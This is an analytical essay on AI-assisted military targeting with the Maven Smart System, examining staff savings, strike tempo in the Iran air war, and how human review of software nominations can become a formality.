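There is less evidence on language models. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) explains that they let people question MSS in ordinary words, which has opened it to many more users. That could save a staff officer from waiting for a specialist. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that during a 38-day air war against 13,000 targets in Iran, users went through 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that such models process) a day. This is heavy use, but it doesn't show how much labor the models saved, because an officer who has to ask five times uses more tokens than one who gets a good answer at once. The supply of models can also be interrupted. MSS relied on Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon told its contractors to remove in 2026 after a dispute over the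 terms of use.

Recognition software also searches much material that no staff ever searched. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's satellite images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. The executive's company sells the images and his figure is surely approximate, but no military employed anywhere near that many analysts for the job. An algorithm that searches those images finds more targets without replacing anyone. It may add work, because someone has to deal with the extra detections.

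From her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points in the decision loop where people had been involved. With MSS, computers replaced people at three of these points, and at a fourth the human became a supervisor. The count shows how far automation had spread but not how many people it replaced, since hundreds might have worked at one point and a single officer at another.

Integration therefore probably explains most of the reduction in work that earlier staffs actually did, while recognition mainly lets a small cell search far more ground. The evidence doesn't support a percentage for either. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a cell can't use thousands of detections if it has to copy each one into another system by hand, and a fast digital workflow processes fewer targets if analysts must find each one by eye. Running the same exercise with the recognition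 models on and then off, leaving the rest of MSS unchanged, would help separate them. The corps's operators came close to doing this when they disabled failing algorithms, but Probasco doesn't report how much slower the cell became.

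## Which tasks stay with people and which new ones appear

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, stated the official position in a video: "Humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. According to DefenseScoop, he credited AI tools with cutting work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but did not name the systems. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported that he told a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop".

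Cooper's promise covers who decides, but not how many people prepare the decision or how long they get. The part of the promise about what not to shoot is also hard to keep. An officer can dismiss a target that the software nominates, but if a model fails to mark a launcher or a filter hides it, nobody has decided to leave it alone. The officer who gives final approval also relies on earlier judgments, several of which need knowledge that may never appear on the screen.

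### What people still have to know

A model can label a building by its shape, but confirming what it is requires finding out who uses it now. In the essay *Kill Chain* (2026), Kevin Baker describes a failure from the 1999 Kosovo war, drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, who served there as a Navy intelligence officer. CIA analysts who wanted to strike a Yugoslav supply directorate had its street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, 440 meters from the intended building, and killed three journalists. State Department staff knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database of facilities didn't include the move. Reviewers didn't catch the mistake because each check relied on the one before. A shared map like the one in MSS would have helped if someone had added the State Department's information,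 but otherwise it would have shown the same wrong record to more people.

Weaponeering depends on what the commander wants to happen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think this work still needs experienced people. They give the example of a building that a commander may want to disable temporarily, disable permanently, or strike only to destroy what is inside. Each aim can call for a different weapon. The choice is also tied to the estimate of civilian harm, which, as Human Rights Watch explains, can change the target, the weapon, and the time and angle of attack. A targeteer may therefore go back and forth between these questions several times. The Air Force's 1998 targeting guide, which Baker quotes, described the work as "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist".

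Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder to hand over, because the two have no common unit. Suppose a strike on a bridge is expected to kill two civilians. The advantage may be large if an enemy brigade will cross tonight but close to nothing if it crossed yesterday, even though the bridge, the weapon and the casualty estimate are the same. The person judging has to know the enemy's likely plans and the commander's own, and ask what the estimate assumes about who is near the bridge at the time of the strike.

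Lawyers need many of the same facts. A digital record can show that a lawyer reviewed a target, but not what the lawyer asked or whether anyone knew the answer. Much of the value of legal advice comes from asking how old a report is, or why the staff believe a workshop makes weapons. In a June 2026 memo, Cooper reminded his commanders that their commitment to the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. Commanders who take it seriously still need someone to tell them what the law requires in a particular case.

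Software can rank targets once someone has given it the rules, but choosing the rules means deciding what the strikes are for. During the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces, demanded 2,000 targets. Baker says this made it easy to justify any target by linking it to the Yugoslav government. A ranking system would have ranked such a list without anyone having to ask whether the targets in the lower half were worth bombing.

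Whoever approves a target needs some sense of how its record came about and who had doubts. On the night of the embassy strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters because he was uneasy about the target. Someone asked him specifically about collateral damage, he couldn't put a concern into words, and the strike went ahead. Conversation can evidently fail to catch an error, but a form that only lets an analyst accept or reject a target has no room for such a doubt, and a busy analyst may not bother to call.

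Finally, someone has to find out what the strike did. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in 2003, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, even though the bombs were precise. He then joined Human Rights Watch, traveled to Iraq and stood in the crater left by a strike he had targeted. An image of that crater could have confirmed that the bomb hit the intended building without showing that the intelligence behind the strike was wrong.

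Judging a system's results by its own output can lead to serious errors. In the late 1960s the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route through Laos, and used computers to predict where convoys would be. The sensors picked up sound and vibration but couldn't distinguish a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese triggered them with recordings of engines. The Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over the campaign, but reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks. The CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. Modern sensors are much better, but a cell still needs evidence that doesn't come from the system that chose the target.

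### Work the software creates

Developers use analysts' answers to improve the models, so a tired analyst who accepts a bus as a launcher can affect many later detections as well as the current strike. Correcting labels therefore takes the same skill as finding launchers by eye, and analysts need enough time to mark unclear images as "unclear."

Someone must also set the threshold, the level of confidence at which the software shows a detection to the staff. Take an area with 100 launchers, using invented figures:

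| Threshold | Launchers marked | Other objects marked | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Low | 90 | 910 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The lower threshold finds 30 more launchers but adds 15 hours of review. A commander who asks for it without adding analysts is in effect asking for faster review. The higher threshold leaves 40 launchers undetected, which could get friendly soldiers killed. Choosing the threshold is therefore a decision about risk and staffing, and it should be recorded under a commander's name.

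Models can also get worse without any visible fault. In Probasco's account, the soldiers noticed that changed weather was degrading an algorithm. The software still worked, but they knew enough to see that it could do better. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe other causes, such as using a model trained on European winters to find tanks in a desert, or giving only blurred images to one trained on sharp ones. They write that tools to detect such failures automatically, or to warn operators when errors become more likely, generally don't exist yet.

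People have to check samples of a model's detections by hand, and small samples are not much use. Suppose the share of detections that are correct falls from its usual 90 percent to 80 percent. In a check of 20 detections, chance alone typically moves the result by about seven points, so the staff could easily miss the drop. In a check of 100, chance moves it by about three points, and they would usually notice. Someone therefore has to examine 100 detections carefully every time conditions change. This check reveals only false detections. To learn what the model is missing, an analyst has to search some images from scratch, which is the work the software was supposed to remove.

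Designing the approval process is another new job. Users of systems like MSS can run steps in sequence or at the same time. If the lawyer reads the folder while the weaponeer is still working, the cell saves time, but the weaponeer may switch to a larger bomb that the lawyer hasn't considered. A well-designed process would send the folder back to the lawyer after such a change. MSS can also limit what people see according to their role or clearance, so a badly chosen setting could keep a relevant report from the person who most needs it. Baker, who worked from public demonstrations and instructional material, writes that the system sends a target either to an officer for approval or on to execution, depending on who is using it. If so, whoever assigns user roles helps determine where in the process a human approves the target.

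Keeping data current may be the largest of these jobs, and it covers friendly units and ammunition as well as enemy sites. The Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Databases of buildings need the same care, since a military site can become a school, as happened at Minab in Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the Pentagon pay for teams at the combatant commands to help with data and evaluation, which would add new staff outside the targeting cell. They also want users to be trained and certified, and both people and algorithms to be retrained regularly.

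The corps's experience also suggests a need for people who can work across professions. Probasco credits much of its success to "trilingual" leaders who understood military operations, the technology and government contracting. An officer who sees a model failing can do little if the contract doesn't allow for a quick change. People with all three skills are presumably rare, and it is unclear how many of the headquarters that now have MSS licenses can find them.

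### Training juniors and working by hand

Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Project Maven, said that intelligence analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks. Few analysts will miss tasks such as retyping coordinates, but some routine work also taught beginners what normal looks like. An analyst who has compared hundreds of dull images with radio reports learns how farm trucks park, which sources tend to be late and when two reports are one report repeated. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that generations of officers learned to double-check information, "sometimes painfully". A junior who joins a cell where the software has already merged the reports gets fewer chances to learn this.

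How serious the loss will be is uncertain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This is only a correlation, since people who were already weaker at it may use the tools more. The studies also don't measure how well targeteers do their jobs. If most of the routine work was copying and formatting, losing it could free time for better training. A headquarters could have juniors judge 50 old cases with known outcomes in a week, far more than they would have followed from start to finish under the old system. But it would have to set aside time for this, whereas the old work provided some training as a by-product.

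A small cell also has fewer junior posts. If people stay for three years and all 20 posts require experience, the headquarters has to find about seven experienced replacements a year while training none of its own. It can take them from other units, but the supply will start to run out once those units have shrunk their cells too. The 1998 targeting guide warned that if targeteers didn't provide a full service, well-meaning but poorly trained groups would step in.

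The second problem arises when the software fails. If 20 people with MSS really do the work of 2,000 without it, those 20 could do only about 1 percent of that work by hand. Suppose a cell handles 100 nominations an hour and the system goes down for three hours. The staff would get through about three nominations and have 297 waiting at the end, many of them out of date. If MSS really makes them only ten times faster, they would get through 30. Either way, they would have to drop most of the targets or approve them with much less checking. Dropping them is far safer for civilians, but troops under fire may be depending on some of those strikes.

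The 2003 cell also used software. The U.S. Air Force wrote at the time that the cell relied on a system called ADOCS, which developers had tested in an experiment the year before. The cell's advantage in a breakdown was that many people around it knew other ways to do parts of the job.

Baker reports that when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours, and that swapping one language model for another often takes only a simple change of settings. Someone still has to test whether the new model answers the same questions as well as the old one. But if the shared map or the network fails, there may be no replacement.

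Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may underestimate the people and time that judgment needs, which could leave forces less resilient when a system fails. Software speeds up some steps much more than others, and leaders who see the fast steps may cut staff or deadlines for the slow ones. A headquarters could reduce the risk by keeping a recent copy of the no-strike list offline, deciding in advance which few kinds of target it would still handle by hand, and regularly running exercises with MSS switched off. It would also need trained people elsewhere who could join the cell at short notice, and paying them would use up part of the staff saving.

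### British-led shifts in 2003

Some evidence that slower human judgment can improve results comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's 2003 study of time-sensitive targeting in the invasion of Iraq. Fyfe had seen the process firsthand as a duty officer in the air operations center. According to Baker's account of the study, British Royal Air Force officers led some of the shifts there. They reconsidered the risks and benefits before approving a strike, while the American leaders pressed ahead. Fyfe credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace and wrote that they often stopped operations from moving too fast. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

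Baker concludes that the delay itself caught mistakes. That is plausible, and Fyfe's remark about operations getting ahead of themselves supports it, but the shift record can't prove it. Baker gives no count of shifts or strikes and no time per decision, so a clean record could easily be luck. Suppose British officers led a third of the shifts, and three serious incidents in the whole campaign could be traced to the cell. If the incidents fell at random, the chance that none happened on a British shift would be (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. With ten incidents, it would be under 2 percent.

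The number of incidents was probably small. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) count 19 American and six British deaths from friendly fire between 21 March and 30 April 2003. The cell's strikes can have caused only some of these deaths at most, because the count covers the whole campaign, and a single incident can kill several people. The count also groups deaths by nationality and doesn't show who was leading the shift. Collateral damage is even harder to count because, as General Moseley complained, the air command often didn't learn promptly what its strikes had done.

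The British also worked under tighter rules of engagement. If those rules excluded the riskiest strikes, British shifts would have had fewer accidents even if their officers had decided as quickly as the Americans. The British may also have approved fewer strikes or worked at quieter hours. A fair comparison would need the number of errors per strike for similar targets, and the number of targets that escaped while the British were deciding.

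Differences in authority could also have played a part. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) wrote that Britain gave its commanders in the theater significant delegated powers, including authority to attack time-sensitive targets rapidly. One witness told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the war, that the senior British commander in the theater, Air Marshal Brian Burridge, had the same delegated authority over collateral damage as the US Secretary of Defense. A British shift leader did not necessarily have that authority, but people near the operation may have more time to think when they can make more decisions without asking permission. The Ministry also wrote that Britain influenced some American target plans, so British caution may have affected targets before any shift began.

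The evidence is still useful because it comes from a participant who thought slowing down had helped and could point to occasions when it did. It supports having someone in the cell who is in the habit of saying "wait" and has the authority to do so. It doesn't show how much delay is useful, or that a slow shift is always careful. Baker goes much further, writing that the corps's exercises with MSS eliminated disagreements about targeting. Probasco describes soldiers still choosing targets and sending them up the chain of command for approval. Nobody has published a count of how often people objected before and after MSS.

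### Jobs cut by policy

Staff numbers can also fall because officials decide to spend less on a task. The Pentagon reportedly reduced its civilian-harm and legal staff in 2025 and 2026. Such cuts shouldn't be counted as labor saved by software. Software can write an air tasking order with fewer people typing, but a headquarters that loses a lawyer also loses the legal advice unless somebody else gives it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of systems like MSS, from taking in data to passing orders to other systems, and none of their examples is legal advice or a judgment of proportionality.

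The two changes can still make each other worse. If four lawyers review 80 targets in a ten-hour day, each handles 20 and has 30 minutes per target. Faster software that doubles the number of targets to 160 leaves 15 minutes for each. If officials then cut two of the lawyers, that falls to seven and a half minutes. The second halving results from a policy decision, which the Pentagon could reverse by hiring two lawyers. People who blame the software for both will look for a technical fix and miss that option.

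Where software does free people, leaders choose what to do with them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this point about ammunition planning, where a commander could use the saved hours to react faster or to review the plan more thoroughly and consider alternatives. Commanders of targeting cells have the same choice, and an army that wants 1,000 decisions an hour will probably use most of the saved time to work faster.

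## A thousand decisions an hour and the time each one gets

In the same paragraph of her brief that describes the 20-person cell, Probasco wrote that army leaders hoped to use MSS so that firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour. "Choosing and dismissing targets" both count as decisions. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025), then head of NGA, used almost the same words in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. He said that army leaders were "trying" to get there, and neither he nor Probasco claimed that any unit had done it.

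Probasco refers to firing units in the plural, so the thousand decisions could come from one rocket brigade or from every battery in a corps. She also doesn't define a high-quality decision. Whitworth told his audience that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but he then recommended measuring how quickly the models reach a conclusion.

### How decisions became hits

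Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) quoted Whitworth's sentence correctly, but other outlets had already misstated the goal. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* used a cautious verb in its headline, but described the goal as helping "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which assigns the work of several units to one person. Apparently the same story ran in Defense News as *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024), with a summary saying that a team of 20 or fewer would identify and strike 1,000 targets every hour.

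Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presents nominating up to 1,000 targets an hour as something MSS can already do. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, converts the aim of 1,000 decisions an hour into one every 3.6 seconds. The division is right, but 3.6 seconds is the time between decisions across the whole force. It would be the time available for each decision only if one person made all of them.

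A unit that rejected 950 nominated targets and struck 50 in an hour would meet the army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour, with a twentieth of the strikes in the Defense News headline. Hitting 1,000 targets an hour would mean 24,000 a day, nearly twice as many as US forces struck in the 38-day air war against Iran.

The daily figures have also changed from targets processed to targets hit. According to GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson says that the system could "process" around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. In the version on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which draws on an excerpt from her book, American forces went from "hitting" fewer than a hundred targets a day to a thousand, and then to 5,000. They have struck far fewer targets a day in Iran. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) gives US Central Command's total for the first month as just over 12,300,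 which would have taken about two and a half days at 5,000 a day.

One newer aim does concern firing. Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, who leads the army's 56th Multi-Domain Command in Germany, wants to be able to fire on 1,500 targets in 24 hours, or about 63 an hour, according to Defense One's *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (2026). That rate would fit 1,000 decisions an hour if staff dismissed 15 of every 16 nominations, though nothing suggests that anyone derived one number from the other.

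### Seconds per decision

The time available for a decision depends on how many people share the work and how many of them must look at each target:

seconds per person per decision = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ (decisions per hour × people who must look at each)

| Case | Reviewers | Decisions an hour | People who look at each | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell of 20, one look | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 72 |
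| Cell of 20, three looks | 20 | 1,000 | 3 | 24 |
| One officer approves everything | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.6 |
| One officer at 30 an hour | 1 | 30 | 1 | 120 |
| One officer at 80 an hour | 1 | 80 | 1 | 45 |

The first two rows overstate the time available for each target, because they are based on all 20 people reviewing targets for the full hour. If each person takes a ten-minute break, the 72 seconds falls to 60. The figures are also based on anyone being able to do any review. If a lawyer must review every target and the cell has two lawyers, each one reviews 500 targets an hour and has about seven seconds for each. The single approving officer in the third row has time to read perhaps 14 words about each target.

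The last two rows come from the only individual rate on record. A senior targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. At 80 an hour, making 1,000 decisions in an hour would take 13 such officers, leaving seven people in a cell of 20 for all the other work. Without Maven it would take 34, more than the whole cell. The newer figures of 1,000 and 5,000 a day are for the system's output, and can't be used to update his estimate without a count of the people involved.

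The speed is his own estimate, not a timed measurement, and "signing off" is ambiguous. It could mean approving a strike or only agreeing that the software has marked a real launcher. In the second case, the decision to strike comes later and takes more time. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an army artillery targeter, perhaps the same man, who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each object.

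The published numbers don't establish whether the drop from 120 seconds to 45 made judgment worse. Suppose that without Maven the officer spent 90 of his 120 seconds opening files and finding the right image, and 30 seconds thinking. If the software cuts the first part to 15 seconds, he can handle 80 targets an hour and still think about each for 30 seconds. But if he needed 60 seconds to think and now takes 30, he handles the same 80 an hour with half the thinking time.

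Averages can also make the army's goal look worse than it is, because dismissals count as decisions and many are easy. In one hour, 20 people have a combined 72,000 seconds of working time. If they dismiss 900 obvious errors and duplicates in ten seconds each, they have 63,000 seconds left for the other 100 targets, or ten and a half minutes per target. An approving officer who sees only those 100 has 36 seconds for each, ten times as long as in the table.

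Army leaders probably have this kind of sorting in mind, and it is a sensible way to run a cell. But it works only if someone can tell in ten seconds which 900 don't matter. If that person wrongly dismisses a launcher, nobody will look at it again, and it may go on to fire at friendly troops.

### Why pressure rises before capacity runs out

Nominations arrive unevenly. One satellite pass may bring a dozen, followed by ten minutes with none. An officer can't use the idle time to review nominations that haven't arrived yet, so cases pile up even when the officer is fast enough on average.

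An officer who needs two minutes per case can handle 30 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of hours from a case's arrival to its decision is 1 ÷ (cases the officer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the hour the officer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number of cases on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
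| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 14 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

The review takes two minutes in every row, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Increasing arrivals from 20 to 28 adds 40 percent to the work and makes the average delay five times as long.

The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that most reviews are short and a few very long. It also assumes that the officer takes cases in order of arrival and never speeds up, and that no case drops out. Real cells break all of these assumptions. For example, they put urgent targets first, and some targets drive away. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average at 28 arrivals an hour would be 16 minutes instead of 30. These are long-run averages, and at that arrival rate an officer who started with no backlog would work for many hours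 before delays grew to match them. But cases still pile up well before arrivals reach 30 an hour, unless both arrivals and reviews are perfectly regular.

The assumption that officers don't speed up is the least realistic. With 14 cases on the desk and a launcher that may leave in 20 minutes, an officer has a strong reason to hurry. At 28 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 120 seconds to 90 reduces the delay from 30 minutes to five. Adding a second officer who shares the same list would reduce it to under three minutes and keep the full two-minute review. But that requires finding another officer, while the first can shorten reviews without asking anyone.

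A fast data link saves little time if the target then waits half an hour for a decision. In the Army Times article, Brigadier General Cogbill says that in the first Scarlet Dragon test, in late 2020, it took 743 minutes to pass one target, an inflatable tank, digitally to the firing unit. By August 2024 it took less than one minute.

Software that speeds up the review helps as long as the number of nominations stays the same. If 28 nominations arrive each hour, an officer who can handle 80 would clear them with an average delay of just over a minute. But the same software also finds more targets. At 78 nominations an hour, the average delay is back to 30 minutes, and the officer now has 45 seconds for each case instead of 120.

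When 13 officers handle 1,000 nominations an hour, the way they divide the work greatly affects how long each nomination takes to get a decision, even though an officer spends 45 seconds on each case either way. If each officer has a separate list, a decision takes about 20 minutes on average. That falls to about two minutes if all 13 take the next case from one shared list, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. A shared system like MSS makes it easier to work from one list, provided that all 13 have the authority to approve the same targets.

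### The pace of strikes in Iran

The war with Iran is the first test of these tools in a very large air campaign. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* counts over 1,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. The exact total is uncertain, and the Jerusalem Post (2026) reported 900 for the first day, 300 for the second and 500 for the third. According to CSIS, the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after Day 10.

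Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, warns in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) against confusing targets, strikes and munitions. One target can take several strikes, and one strike can involve several bombs. In the first days of the war, Israel reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, while Airwars estimated that Israel had hit around 2,000 targets. The table therefore uses targets as its unit, except for the army's aim.

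| What the figure counts | Per day | Per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, army aim | 24,000 | 1,000 | Probasco |
| Targets fired on, aim of the 56th Multi-Domain Command | 1,500 | 63 | Defense One |
| Targets struck, Israel in Lebanon, first day of escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | 67 | Airwars |
| Targets struck, US in Iran, first day | Over 1,000 | 42 | CSIS |
| Targets struck, US in Iran, after Day 10 | 300 to 500 | 13 to 21 | CSIS |
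| Targets struck, US in Yemen, 2025 | Just under 20 | 0.8 | Airwars |

The Iran figures don't show how close the US military came to the army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour, because they leave out the nominations that staff rejected. To reach that rate on the first day, staff would have had to reject about 23 nominations for every target struck.

The strike total also isn't proof that anyone hurried, because outsiders don't know how many people approved targets or when they did it. A single officer approving 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, without sleep, would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work over the same period would have had over 14 minutes per target, as would one officer who approved them all in eight-hour days over the month before the war.

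The first day's targets were probably prepared long in advance. CSIS writes that US forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list, and planned air strikes normally follow the 72-hour cycle. Israel also prepared in advance. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a British defense think tank, describes Israeli systems that "bank" thousands of targets before a conflict and keep updating them. The Lebanon campaign fits this pattern, since Israel's daily count fell from 1,600 to 280 within the week. However, approvals given that early can go out of date.

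The later phase in Iran would be a better place to look for rushed reviews. CSIS thinks the original list was running out by then, so staff had to identify new targets, confirm them and plan the attacks while the war went on. At 500 targets a day, one approver on duty around the clock would have just under three minutes for each, less any time spent on nominations that were rejected. Three approvers on duty at once would have nearly nine. Without the number of approvers, these figures can't show whether reviews were rushed.

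It is equally hard to say how much of the pace was due to software. Manson told Hendrix that AI was not necessarily the reason for the thousand targets on the first day, and Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

### More targets or a longer look

In their explainer on MSS, CSIS argue that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", since people still validate the labels that the software proposes. That is possible, but it depends on what a headquarters does with the time it saves. Return to the officer who spent 90 seconds gathering information and 30 seconds thinking, and whose software has cut the gathering to 15:

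| Targets an hour | Seconds gathering | Seconds thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30, without the software | 90 | 30 |
| 80 | 15 | 30 |
| 50 | 15 | 57 |
| 30 | 15 | 105 |

An officer who handles 80 targets an hour turns the whole gain into output, while one who stays at 30 has three and a half times as long to think about each target. A commander can choose any pace in between, but can't get both 80 targets an hour and 105 seconds of thought on each without more officers. A RUSI paper makes a related point about Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect the country's sensors and weapons. According to UK Defence Journal, it argues that legal and ethical checks can't speed up a targeting cycle, just as friction can't speed up a moving object. Someone therefore has to set time aside for these checks.

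Officers have serious reasons to want more output, since a launcher left alone for an hour may fire in that time, and an army under attack by a large enemy could face thousands of targets at once. Colonel Jeff Pickler, Carpenter's deputy, said that there will never be enough people to process all the data and that striking as many as 1,500 targets a day will require automation, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Carpenter hopes that being able to respond on that scale would deter an attack on NATO.

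However, faster approval leads to more strikes only if approval is what limits them. CSIS attributes the slower pace of strikes in Iran after the first day partly to the cost and scarcity of long-range missiles, and the later limit of 300 to 500 a day partly to aircraft maintenance and crew rest. Another likely cause was the time needed to develop new targets, which software could help reduce, but software can't replace missiles or remove the need for crews to rest.

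Suppose a force can strike 500 targets a day and its staff reject half of all nominations. The staff must then make 1,000 decisions a day, which the army wants to be able to make in an hour. If a cell with 20 people on duty spreads them over 24 hours, each target can have almost 29 minutes of one person's time, or nearly ten minutes each from three people. Even at 1,500 strikes a day, three reviewers could spend more than three minutes each on every nomination. A factory or a headquarters building will still be there half an hour later, but some launchers will have moved, so the cell would have to review those first.

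## When human review stops catching errors

Extra minutes per target protect people only if the reviewer uses them to tell wrong nominations from right ones. Human review is nominal when the reviewer approves wrong nominations as readily as right ones. Nominal review can still look careful, because the log can show a name and a time for every target and an official can truthfully say that a human approved each strike.

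A high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is a formality. If software sends a cell 1,000 nominations and 990 are right, even a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations approved, of 10 | Right nominations approved, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 990 | 99.0% |
| Careful but fallible | 2 | 980 | 98.2% |
| Refuses 18 at random | About 10 | About 972 | 98.2% |
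| Approves everything | 10 | 990 | 100% |

The careful reviewer and the random one approve the same share of nominations, but the careful one stops eight of the ten wrong strikes and the random one will probably stop none. Telling them apart requires knowing which nominations were wrong. Without that knowledge, the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" could belong in any row of the table.

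### Four conditions for a real review

A reviewer needs time, information independent of the system, the competence to interpret it, and the freedom to refuse. Suppose software marks a long truck at the edge of a village as a missile launcher. The truck is actually a drilling rig, and a patrol's photograph from the day before shows men using it to dig a well. Four officers review the nomination, and each lacks one of these four requirements.

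Four officers can all approve a strike on a drilling rig that software has misidentified as a missile launcher, each for a different reason, and leave log entries that look the same. The first has ten seconds and never opens the photograph. The second has ten minutes but no photograph, so she checks the satellite image the software used against a language model's summary of that image, and finds that they agree. The third has the time and the photograph but isn't familiar with launchers or drilling rigs, and takes the mast for a missile. The fourth recognizes the rig at once, but his commander demands a written explanation for every refusal and none for an approval, and has already reprimanded him twice for holding up strikes.

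A lack of independent information is probably the hardest of these problems for officers in a cell to notice. They usually know when they are rushed or under pressure, but an officer who spends ten minutes comparing a label with a summary based on the same image may believe the check was thorough.

### What missed errors add up to

The harm from weak review depends on how much passes through it:

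wrong targets approved = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If 10 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors lets 40 through, and one who catches 20 percent lets 80 through. Changes in the software can raise or lower the number of errors that get through.

| Nominations | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
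|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |

If nominations double while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60 to 20 percent, wrong approvals quadruple. Halving the software's error rate would offset the whole fall in the share caught. With an error rate of 1 percent, even a useless reviewer lets through fewer wrong targets than a good reviewer of the poorer software. This is a serious argument for improving the models, but error rates can rise without warning. If the rate rises from 1 to 10 percent on a day when nobody is really checking, 100 wrong targets get through for every 1,000 nominations.

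The effect of removing a reviewer from a targeting cell depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two people review every nomination, 100 nominations are wrong, and each person catches 60 percent of the errors. If they work from different information and their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 60 percent of the 40 errors that the first missed, leaving 16, so removing one reviewer adds 24 wrong targets. If both look at the same screen and miss the same errors, 40 remain whether the cell has one reviewer or two. A headquarters can't tell from a staffing chart which case applies.

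Reviewers can also wrongly refuse valid targets. Of the 1,000 nominations, 900 are valid. A reviewer who turns down every fifth nomination without looking rejects 20 of the 100 errors but also 180 valid targets, and 10 percent of the approved list is still wrong. This is nominal review with a 20 percent catch rate, so the catch rate means little without the share of valid targets refused.

Distrust of a machine can also kill civilians. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

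Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. An officer who reviews 30 nominations an hour meets a wrong one every 20 minutes on average if the error rate is 10 percent, but only every three hours and 20 minutes if it is 1 percent. The officer's own doubts also become a worse guide. Suppose an officer feels uneasy about 80 percent of wrong nominations and 5 percent of right ones:

| Error rate | Doubts about wrong nominations, per 1,000 | Doubts about right nominations, per 1,000 | Share of doubts that are justified |
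|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 14% |
| 0.1% | About 1 | About 50 | 2% |

The officer is equally perceptive in every row, but with the best software, nearly every doubt the officer raises is a false alarm. Each one delays a strike and perhaps annoys a commander, and after a few weeks many people would stop speaking up.

Some research supports this. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. The review found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That finding compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so it doesn't measure how far the share of errors people catch falls as errors become rarer.

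### Experiments with AI advice

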